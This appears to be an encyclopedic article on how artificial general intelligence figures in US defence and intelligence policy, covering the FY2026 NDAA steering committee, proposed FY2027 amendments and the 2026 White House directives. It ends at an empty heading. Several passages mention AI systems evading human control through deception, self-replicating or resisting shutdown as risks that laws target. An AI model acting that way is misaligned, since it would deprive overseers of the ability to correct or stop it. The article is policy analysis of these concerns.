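# Artificial general intelligence in national security policy

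## What AGI means and how it entered security policy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The term originated among AI researchers, and defence policymakers rarely used it until a few years ago. Since 2025, governments have begun to include AGI in defence law, instructions to intelligence agencies and proposed bans, although it has no agreed test or legal definition.

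The strongest AI models of December 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Whether that already counts as AGI depends on the definition, and definitions differ widely.

### AGI, superintelligence and frontier models

AGI is usually explained by contrast with narrow AI. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes narrow AI as performing one task or a small range of tasks, such as recognising images or transcribing speech, whereas AGI would match people at every cognitive task. All AI was narrow until the early 2020s, when large language models began to blur the distinction. These models learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, summarise, program and, in a limited way, reason.

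"Every task" is a stricter standard than "most tasks", and other definitions use different standards. METR's *AGI*, a short brief from a research group that measures what AI systems can do, collects several. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes highly autonomous systems that do better than humans at most work of economic value. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels, starting with systems on a par with unskilled people. The chatbots of the time already qualified for this lowest level, "Emerging AGI". Some business leaders have preferred an economic measure, such as $100 billion in profits. One of the earliest definitions appeared in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, in which Mark Gubrud described machines that could stand in for human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations.

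Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports two results from a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The researchers' median estimate for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. Advisers could therefore use the same survey to tell a minister to expect AGI by 2047 or in the next century.

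Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people across most fields. It is a higher standard than AGI, but many researchers expect it to follow AGI, perhaps quickly if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Since 29 September 2026, the US government's official name for all AI has been "Super Intelligence" (SI), so an SI programme in a federal document may have nothing to do with superintelligence in this sense.

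A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is no longer there by 2026. The term applies to models that already exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped guide, similarly covers the most capable general-purpose systems and their risks, whether or not anyone would call those systems AGI. Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* notes that writers often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably.

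### The narrow systems that defence policy grew up around

For most of its history, military AI meant something much more modest than AGI. In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS*, Aftergood (2019) passed on a Congressional Research Service list of the military uses then under research, which included intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations, and command and control. Target recognition is the standard example of such a system. A program learns from labelled images to pick out an object such as a tank, and the armed forces can test it on more images of the same kind before they field it. The resulting policy questions are how often the program errs and who authorises the strike.

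A general system has no fixed job. One model may draft a supply schedule, look for flaws in an adversary's software and answer questions about a virus, and its makers cannot list in advance everything that users will ask of it. Testing the model on one of these jobs gives a commander little information about how it will do the others. Private companies also tend to build these models mainly for civilian customers, whereas rules on weapons testing are designed for military buyers who know what a system is for.

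### Four kinds of American policy instrument

Much of the American debate about AGI concerns four kinds of document, which differ in who writes them, whom they bind and how long they last.

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law in which Congress sets defence policy. It authorises military spending, although separate appropriations acts provide the money. Members of Congress also use it to create new bodies and assign tasks to the Pentagon. The intelligence authorization act does the same for the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other intelligence agencies. Part of it is usually secret, and Congress often passes it inside the NDAA.

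An instruction in an NDAA is law, but the Pentagon may still not carry it out on time. The fiscal 2019 act ordered the Secretary of Defense to define AI by 13 August 2019, and Aftergood recounts that the date passed without a definition, even though AI is far easier to define than AGI. The same could happen with Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 act, which orders the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI.

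The other two instruments come from the president. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it reaches private companies only through powers that the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president. For example, President Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sought more record-keeping on foreigners who rent American cloud computing, including those who train large models on it. For this it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a statute on national emergencies with a foreign source. A later president can revoke an order without a vote in Congress, as President Trump did with this one in January 2025.

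A national security memorandum is a presidential instruction to the agencies that handle defence, intelligence and foreign affairs. Within the government, it has much the same force as an executive order and a successor can withdraw it just as easily, but the president may keep some or all of it secret.

### What the 2021 commission made of AGI

The fiscal 2019 NDAA also set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which did more than any other body to shape American thinking on military AI before ChatGPT. The act gave the commission a five-part working definition of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the commission's final report, reproduces this definition, which is broad enough to include both software that learns from data and systems "designed to think or act like a human" but does not mention AGI.

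The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence approved its *Final Report* (2021) in March 2021, after two years of work. The commission wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" within four years, as Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported. The report's executive summary reads as a programme for adopting narrow AI faster than China, and does not mention AGI. The commission asked for $32 billion a year in non-defence AI research by 2026, a lead of at least two generations over China in chipmaking, and a public commitment that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

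The background chapter of the commission's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) has one paragraph on AGI, under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". It describes AGI as a phrase that "some researchers" use for the goal of extending AI beyond narrow expertise. The commissioners thought that more general methods would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security if anyone achieved them. But they judged the necessary breakthroughs to be "decades away and in no way guaranteed", and they recommended only that the United States not shy away from studying and working towards them. The final version keeps the heading and the opening observation that AI's competence so far had been narrow and deep, unlike people's.

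That view looks complacent in hindsight, but it was common at the time. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* reports that in the 2010s the median AI researcher expected AGI in the second half of the century. In the same chapter, the commissioners also noted the evidence that would soon undermine this view, remarking that few people five years earlier would have predicted programs whose prose was almost indistinguishable from a human's. They took this as a sign that forecasting is hard and went on to other topics.

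### Why the Biden documents were about models

By the time of the 2023 order, language models had hundreds of millions of users, and their developers were publicly warning about them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent academics and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. The order, issued five months later, still did not mention AGI.

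The order defines 33 terms, but AGI is not one of them. Its central term is "dual-use foundation model", which roughly means a large model that is trained on broad data, works in many settings, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its three examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

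Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 used the term "frontier AI model", meaning roughly a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance, and again did not mention AGI. It directed the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two such models before their release, to look for capabilities that might threaten national security.

The drafters did not explain the choice in either text, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork. The most likely reason is that an official can find out who is training a large model and test whether it helps a novice make a pathogen. The order's reporting rule also had a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a company can calculate itself. If a rule had referred to AGI instead, nobody could have said which companies it applied to or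 when it took effect.

The White House also had reason to leave the term "AGI" out of an order it wanted to last, because the term had a poor reputation. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of long-range technology forecasts, quotes Helen Toner's 2024 testimony to Congress. Toner, a director at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, said that people in policy circles tended to dismiss AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies pursued it in earnest.

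The order does not use the term AGI, but it covers one of the main dangers that writers on AGI describe, which is that a system could evade human control through deception. The model-based approach gives officials a reason to test each new system, but no instructions for what to do once a system can do most of what people do.

### How official interest grew in 2024

AGI moved closer to the centre of security policy during 2024, partly because forecasts of its arrival kept getting shorter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said early that year that AGI was about five years off. Sarma and colleagues find the same shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. By early 2026, some leaders of frontier laboratories were talking of one to four years. It is harder for planners to leave a technology to the research agencies when it might arrive within a presidential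 term or two than when it is decades away.

Reports to the government also began to draw nuclear comparisons. In early 2024, a study commissioned by the US government compared the destabilising potential of advanced AI and AGI to the introduction of nuclear weapons. According to TIME magazine's account, carried by OODA Loop, the study's three authors spent more than a year on it and spoke with more than 200 officials, experts and AI company workers. In November, a panel that advises Congress on China urged an effort modelled on the Manhattan Project to win the race to AGI, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

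The change is clearest in the career of Ylli Bajraktari, executive director of the 2021 commission. Bajraktari's *Letter from the Executive Director* listed three points on which nearly everyone the commission consulted had agreed, none of them about AGI: that AI is enormously powerful, that investment is urgent, and that democratic principles should guide its use. In September 2024 Bajraktari published "The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency Is Coming" in *Foreign Policy*. Four months later the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank Bajraktari now leads, complained in a memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), that China had at least two national programmes openly aimed at AGI and the United States had none by that name.

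A sceptical official could reasonably have concluded from this evidence that AGI deserved a plan, but still have had no idea when the plan would be needed. The capabilities were real and improving, and anyone could try them. The forecasts are weaker evidence. Laboratory leaders were predicting the success of their own products, and *Making AI Inevitable* points out that policymakers have often deferred to an overlapping circle of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers. Sarma and colleagues, who think the shift towards earlier dates is meaningful, concede that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its record against.

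### Three views of what to do about it

Since then the argument has settled into three broad positions. The first treats AGI as a distinct security problem that the state should plan for as it plans for a war or a pandemic. In testimony titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, for example, RAND researcher Mitre (2025) argued that the government should decide in advance what it would do if people lost control of an AI system or if China took a surprise lead.

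Such planning assumes that someone will build the technology, which supporters of a ban or a licensing system do not accept. They want governments to forbid superintelligence, or to require developers to get permission before training systems that might lead to it, because they believe a state cannot manage a system it cannot control. Their arguments are closer to the 2023 extinction statement than to anything in the commission's report.

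The remaining group would not treat AGI as a separate category. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an opinion article, calls AGI an arbitrary term with no clear definition and a poor guide to the questions of national AI policy. The article appeared in July, just after the Trump White House published an AI Action Plan that does not mention AGI, and it welcomed the omission.

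## The Pentagon's legal duty to plan for AGI

Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA, which became law on 18 December 2025, orders the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to consider AI more advanced than any that exists, up to and including AGI. The committee can study and recommend, but the section gives it no budget and no authority over the companies that build the models.

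### Who sits on the committee

Thirteen officials sit on the committee because of their posts. The Deputy Secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, its second-ranking officer, co-chair it. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau are each represented by their second-in-command. The other members are the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence; the comptroller, who manages the budget; and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who runs the Pentagon's AI office.

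These people have a large say in what the military buys and how it trains, so anything they agree on has a fair chance of becoming policy. But they are very busy, and officials of this rank often send someone else to meetings. The list omits the under secretary for policy, whose office handles defence strategy, although the Secretary can add representatives from elsewhere in the department.

Outsiders can get a seat only if the Secretary appoints them as representatives of "innovation centers", which belong to regional networks that can include companies and universities. The Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the CIA have no seats, even though a crisis over AGI would probably involve all of them.

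### What it must study

The committee has six duties. The first is to write a policy for how the Pentagon will evaluate, adopt and govern systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and limit their risks. Read literally, this wording means that each time a company releases a model, the committee should shift its attention to whatever comes next.

The committee must also forecast how the technology will develop over several time horizons. The law lists subjects to examine, including frontier models, world models (which learn to predict how their surroundings will change), software agents, chips modeled on the brain, and the infrastructure needed to run new systems at scale. Using several horizons is sensible because forecasts of AGI vary widely.

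The committee has to assess where adversaries' military use of AI is heading, including any attempt to build AGI, and then develop options for defending against it. The section does not name China or any other country.

The remaining duties deal with the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI. The committee must assess how building it into the department's networks would affect commanders, and write a strategy for adopting and overseeing it. The strategy must cover funding, staff, measurable goals and people's ability to override the system. It must also set out guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical". That wording would let the Pentagon conclude that human decisions are too slow to be practical in some kinds of fighting.

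Except for the forecast, which covers the technology in general, these duties concern the Pentagon's AI or an adversary's. None of the six requires the committee to plan for an American company losing control of its own system, one of the emergencies that Mitre testified the government should prepare for. The committee could discuss this in its forecast but could also submit a complete report without mentioning it.

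The committee must meet at least once every three months. The Deputy Secretary must report its findings to the defence committees of Congress by 31 January 2027 and must publish the unclassified part of the report, which may include a classified annex. The whole section of the law expires on 31 December 2027.

### How the law differs from Senator Rounds's bill

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, first proposed the committee on 31 July 2025 in S. 2604 (2025), a short bill that called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Section 1535 changed the bill's subject and tone but kept most of its structure, including the same officials, the same co-chairs, and the same dates for the committee to be set up, report and end.

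| Matter | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AGI | Advanced AI, including AGI |
| Definition of AGI | Included | None |
| Forecast | Current path towards AGI | Expected path over several time horizons |
| Adversaries | Their progress towards AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Strategy | Adoption of AGI | "Risk-informed" adoption, governance and oversight of advanced or general-purpose AI |
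| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical |
| Human override | Not mentioned | Part of the required assessment |
| Funding | Resources needed, including purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Public-private partnerships | Ways to use them for adoption | Not mentioned |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

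Rounds's bill reads as a plan to acquire AGI. It called for an adoption strategy and detailed how to pay for it. The final law also expects the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI, but much more of it concerns what could go wrong, including a new duty to write a policy on risk. Changing the committee's subject from AGI to advanced AI also made its work less dependent on a disputed idea, because it will still have plenty to do if AGI turns out to be decades away.

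Neither text explains the changes, and Rounds and the negotiators do not appear to have explained them publicly. They may have wanted to avoid a dispute over what AGI means. If so, they left that dispute to the committee, which must now plan for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI even though the law doesn't define it. Because the compromise bill didn't define AGI, DefenseScoop's article about it, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, borrowed a definition from IBM, which requires AI to match people at any task. That is a harder standard than the "most cognitive tasks" in Rounds's bill.

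### No public trace so far

The deadline for setting up the committee was 1 April 2026. As of early December, there is no readily visible public record that it exists, such as an announcement, a publication or a list of members beyond the one in the statute. The law requires the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman to lead it.

The lack of public news is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline. The law does not require an announcement or public minutes, and there would be few appointments to report because nearly all the members hold their seats automatically. The committee could meet for months without anyone outside the Pentagon knowing. Its name may also have changed, since the September 2026 order renaming AI applies to official reports and correspondence.

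The Pentagon has missed this kind of deadline before, including the August 2019 deadline Congress set for defining AI. The report due at the end of January will be the first real evidence of whether it is complying with this law, because the report is the only thing the law requires it to publish.

### The office that would do the work

Generals and under secretaries will not write technology forecasts themselves, and Section 1535 does not specify who will. The Pentagon's AI office is the obvious candidate, but it has been unsettled for the past couple of years.

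A 2021 memo made the head of that office the department's senior official for data and AI. The post was meant to be "empowered", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The officer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until 2025, when the Pentagon moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts feared that the move would reduce the office's influence. Andrew Mapes, then its acting second-in-command, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that being closer to the rest of the Pentagon's research effort had instead let the office move much faster.

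Both could be right, since a team can deliver software faster and still lose influence over policy. The steering committee partly makes up for the demotion by seating the AI chief beside the Deputy Secretary and the AI chief's superior.

#### Assessing the models already in use

Section 1533 of the same act, the FY2026 NDAA (2025), also orders the Secretary to create a team, headed by the AI chief, to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses or might buy. The team must set standards for performance, documentation, testing and security, and decide how much scrutiny each use needs based on its risk. Its members come from the armed services, the combatant commands and the offices that handle technology and procurement.

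Section 1533 does not mention AGI and applies mainly to "major" AI systems. To count as major, a system must be tied to an important information system, have at least 500 users in the department each year, and support either military operations or the department's ordinary business. Systems still in research or testing do not count, so this assessment would not cover even an experimental model that came close to AGI until the Pentagon put it to use.

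The two timetables are poorly coordinated. The Pentagon had to set up the team by 1 June 2026, and it is unclear whether it met that date either. The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish its assessment framework. The steering committee's report is due four months earlier, so senior leaders must recommend how to evaluate future systems before the department has decided how to evaluate current ones. The Pentagon must finish assessing its major systems by 1 January 2028, one day after the steering committee lapses.

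A policy for AGI would have to be based on tests that show what a system can do and whether operators can stop it. If the Pentagon cannot yet run such tests on the models it already has, the committee's policy will be only a statement of intentions. Section 1533 lets the team use assessments by other federal agencies, which would save time.

#### The Super Intelligence Office

This autumn the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, following the president's September order. It still handles the military's everyday AI, and its head, Cameron Stanley, promised that existing programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted".

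The office now discloses less about itself than before. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the leadership page of the office's redesigned website listed only two people, Stanley and Mapes, though earlier versions had named others. Pentagon spokespeople gave no updated account of how the office is organised and would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that American commanders use to combine intelligence and follow a battle. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's director had left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty.

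Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, accepted that new teams reorganise but thought the name of Maven's director was too important to withhold. Contractors, members of Congress and the troops who use these tools need to know who is responsible for them. The incomplete website makes it harder to check whether the Pentagon is carrying out Sections 1533 and 1535, but it does not show that the office is badly run. The account of the empty posts comes from one unnamed person.

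#### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides better evidence about the office's capacity. Its report of 14 October 2026 examined the AI office's division for promoting responsible use. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the responsible AI plan that the Pentagon adopted in 2022 were still incomplete.

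The GAO also found that the working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other work, such as guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organising meetings. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing shortage and give the council a formal charter.

The division may have hired people since February. The council is still an uncomfortable precedent for the steering committee, because it was also a group of officials with other jobs who were supposed to meet regularly about AI risk, and it stopped meeting when its organisers became busy. The steering committee is better protected against this, since a statute sets its meetings and much more senior people chair it. But it will need specialists to prepare its work, and the Pentagon has struggled to fill its existing posts on AI risk.

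### What a duty to study can achieve

A study can do a lot even without new powers. It makes people spend time on a subject they would otherwise leave to the research agencies. It also produces a document with the Deputy Secretary's authority, which members of Congress can cite to the department when they write the next budget. The report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was influential even though the commission could not compel anyone to act.

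The commission had advantages that the steering committee lacks. It worked for two years, whereas the committee has at most ten months between its set-up deadline and its report. The commission was also independent, while the committee consists largely of senior officials examining their own department. These officials are unlikely to tell Congress that their services are unprepared, at least in the public part of their report.

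Most of the work that Section 1535 requires would be useful even if AGI never arrived. Commanders need to be able to override ordinary AI, and the Pentagon needs to know what China is doing with it. Someone who considers AGI a marketing term could support nearly all of the section if the references to AGI were removed. This strongly supports the wider wording that Congress chose.

The law is much weaker on what happens afterwards. It requires only one report, with no updates, although assessments in this field are often out of date within a year. It doesn't oblige the Pentagon to act on the findings or name any event, such as a test result or an intelligence warning, that would trigger a plan. Officials who don't want to make a decision can also use a committee to delay it by saying that the matter is under review.

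Section 1535 also sets no penalty for missing the deadline, though Congress can put more pressure on officials. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a Senate bill with many reporting duties and several limits on officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Without such limits, Section 1535's force depends on whether members of Congress ask for the report in February and object strongly if it isn't there.

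### Attempts to go further in the fiscal 2027 bill

In March 2026, With Honor Action (2026), a group that works with veterans in Congress, asked senators to go further. Its list of twenty proposed provisions for the fiscal 2027 NDAA included two on AGI. One would add China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. The other would make the AI chief responsible for preparing the department for threats from AGI.

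The proposal about the annual China report is modest, but it would fix one of the main defects of Section 1535 by giving Congress a yearly update instead of a single study.

A much longer version of the other idea reached the House in June. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, submitted an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the AI chief. It shares some wording with With Honor Action's description and goes well beyond Section 1535:

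- The AI chief would define tiers of AGI for the department's own use, to guide intelligence collection and purchasing.
- Staff would run wargames about AGI crises and write response plans, including how to work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters.
- A dedicated cell would track the progress of China and other adversaries, with a secret assessment at least once a year.
- The department would study how to keep the most dangerous systems from spreading, drawing on the rules that protect nuclear secrets.
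- It would also assess whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself, in a single, highly secure project.

Harrigan's amendment would address several complaints about Section 1535. The response plans would cover what to do in an emergency, and the AI chief would have to identify gaps in the department's legal authority to carry out those plans. The reports would be annual and measured against set benchmarks, and would include an explanation for each benchmark missed. At least half the technical staff would need graduate-level education in AI or equivalent experience.

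All this would fall to an office that already has too few people for its present work. The amendment's special hiring authority and staff exchanges with AI companies would help, but those companies can pay far more than the government. Harrigan seems to have anticipated the problem, because the amendment also requires yearly figures on how many posts the office has filled and how many people have left.

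Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, took a different approach in an amendment to the same bill (2026). The amendment never uses the term AGI, but it would order a review of catastrophic risks from the Pentagon's use of advanced AI and then forbid spending on certain systems. These would include any that the Secretary had found to pose an unacceptable risk to human control, and any that could improve themselves substantially, copy themselves or resist shutdown without human permission.

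Foushee's amendment defines advanced AI by a compute threshold of 10²³ operations or by scores on tests that the Secretary would choose. The threshold is a thousandth of the main one in Biden's 2023 order, so it would cover models that are now several years old. The spending ban is also broad. It would cover any system that "could through reasonably foreseeable use or modification" behave in one of the forbidden ways, and a Pentagon lawyer might struggle to certify that a capable agent could not do so. Vague wording would do more harm in a ban, which could take useful software away from the troops, than in a study, which would only waste time.

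Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, submitted two shorter amendments. One would widen a definition in the bill to cover AI that might threaten the chain of command or cause a widespread loss of human control. The other (2026) would state, as a nonbinding "sense of Congress," that the government should work with AI companies on research to control self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems.

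It is unclear whether any of the four amendments entered the bill. Members submit far more amendments than the House can debate, and the House Rules Committee decides which ones reach the floor. The section summaries in the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee text, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, cover a programme for reporting AI incidents, faster deployment of AI models and an update of the policy on autonomous weapons, but do not mention AGI. The deployment framework would add to the AI chief's duties.

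The bill has moved slowly. MeriTalk reported that the House committee approved its version 44–12 on 4 June and the Senate committee approved its own 18–9 on 12 June. The full House passed its text in July. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate on S. 4784 failed 50–46 on 14 July because it needed 60 votes. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still used the committee version as the Senate text when comparing the two chambers' bills.

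Lawmakers were still working on the bill in early December. Until they finish, Section 1535 remains the Pentagon's main legal instruction on AGI, and the only report it requires is due in eight weeks.

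## How the White House and intelligence agencies oversee the most capable models

While the Pentagon's steering committee is supposed to plan for AI that does not exist yet, the White House has spent much of 2026 on models that companies already have or are about to release. It treats the strongest of these models as a security matter but does not use AGI as a legal category, and neither of its two main directives, an executive order of 2 June and a memorandum of 5 June, mentions the term.

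The June directives were a change of course. For more than a year after President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, companies had been fairly free to act as they chose. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an Arms Control Association article, sees the directives as a move to a "more cautious, custodial stance".

The main reason for the order was the risk of hacking. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), advanced models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex cyber operations with very little human help. Such a model is dangerous in the wrong hands even if it is poor at everything else, so officials could act without defining AGI.

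### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about computer security. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government networks. It also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The order called for helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities with defensive tools, including the strongest AI models where appropriate.

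Section 3 of the order deals with the models themselves. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to design a system with these steps:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
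2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others in the Pentagon.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

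The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The government could have a model for a month, and selected companies could then have it for several more weeks, before anyone else could use it. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still comply with the framework.

Developers don't have to take part. The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the final text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May, so this was probably not a last-minute concession. However, the statement limits only what officials can do under Section 3. They keep their powers under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department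 used ten days later to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### What a secret hacking test can catch

The classified benchmark is a capability threshold, unlike the compute threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Developers keep getting more from the same computing power, so a fixed number of operations becomes a worse guide to danger over time. Testing what a model can do avoids this problem, but the developer has to build at least part of the model first.

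There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A realistic hacking test might contain methods that criminals could copy, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it equally to competing companies. Officials can choose whether to share their assessments with developers and researchers, which they may do "as appropriate".

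The more serious limitation is that the benchmark covers only cyber operations. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or do the work of a whole AI research team, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The strongest general models usually are, because hacking depends heavily on programming and planning, so the test will probably catch most of the models that people worry about as AGI. But the order directs officials to examine those models only for cyber dangers, whereas Biden's definition also included weapons and the evasion of human control.

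#### Who reviews the models

A voluntary review process managed within the Commerce Department has already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). The order gives Commerce only a consulting role, and it is unclear whether these reviews are part of the order's framework. The NSA may be running the secret hacking tests while Commerce looks at other risks, but this is a guess.

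The Commerce Department has a small testing centre that grew out of Biden's AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the same report (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

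The account of the reporting line comes from unnamed sources. Such an arrangement would have an innocent reason, since the White House needs to hear quickly if a new model is dangerous. But the president's staff also want American companies to win the AI race, and a favourable review is less credible if they can influence the reviewers. Now that publication has ended, it is harder to check whether they do.

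### The June memorandum to security agencies

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum. Trump's memorandum is mainly about getting powerful models to American soldiers and intelligence officers, while the order is mainly about defending against what other people might do with them. According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memorandum reflects a growing view in the White House that the agencies have been too slow to adopt these models.

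The memorandum directs the whole "national security enterprise", which includes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a security role, to build relationships with AI companies. Defense One's summary of DiMolfetta (2026), *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, singles out the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as the agencies directed to make these relationships "deep, proactive". The FBI's director is one of the memorandum's 15 addressees, but the public text gives the bureau no task of its own.

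The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, has many tasks. Most are joint work with the Pentagon, the NSA or both, and were due within 120 days, by 3 October:

- Update purchasing rules so that agencies can quickly get the newest models from several suppliers.
- Form partnerships with willing companies to protect their AI, which could include sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet staff and securing data centres.
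- Write a strategy for managing AI risks, with minimum security practices for the agencies.
- Agree on standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

The partnerships should also help companies resist "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on many answers from a stronger one. White House officials review the risk strategy and the testing methods before any publication, so the agencies may have met the deadline without the public seeing the results.

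The director must also give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States, including chips, models and other governments' AI policies. This instruction, the most relevant to AGI, is broad enough to cover a Chinese AGI project, but analysts could satisfy it by studying chip factories and battlefield software instead. The public text does not require them to estimate how close China is to AGI.

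#### Control over AI the government depends on

The memorandum also tries to keep the government from losing access to AI it relies on. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, weaken or materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

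A commander would want this rule because it could stop a supplier from switching off a system in the middle of an operation. But the rule could also delay a safety fix. A developer that found a model behaving dangerously might need the government's approval before changing or disabling the military's version.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and it makes research on controllability a priority. But it applies this aim to AI that the agencies use, so it gives no instructions for responding if a company loses control of a model in its own laboratory. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term in its public instructions. A classified annex, due in early September, may use it.

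Klare counts the memorandum as evidence of greater caution. The privacy group EPIC took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum calls for more protection of American models against theft and tampering, which supports Klare. But EPIC also has a point, because the memorandum cancelled Biden's guidance on how security agencies should use AI before a replacement was ready. How far this loosened the rules depends on the new guidance, some of which is secret.

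### What Congress asked of the intelligence agencies

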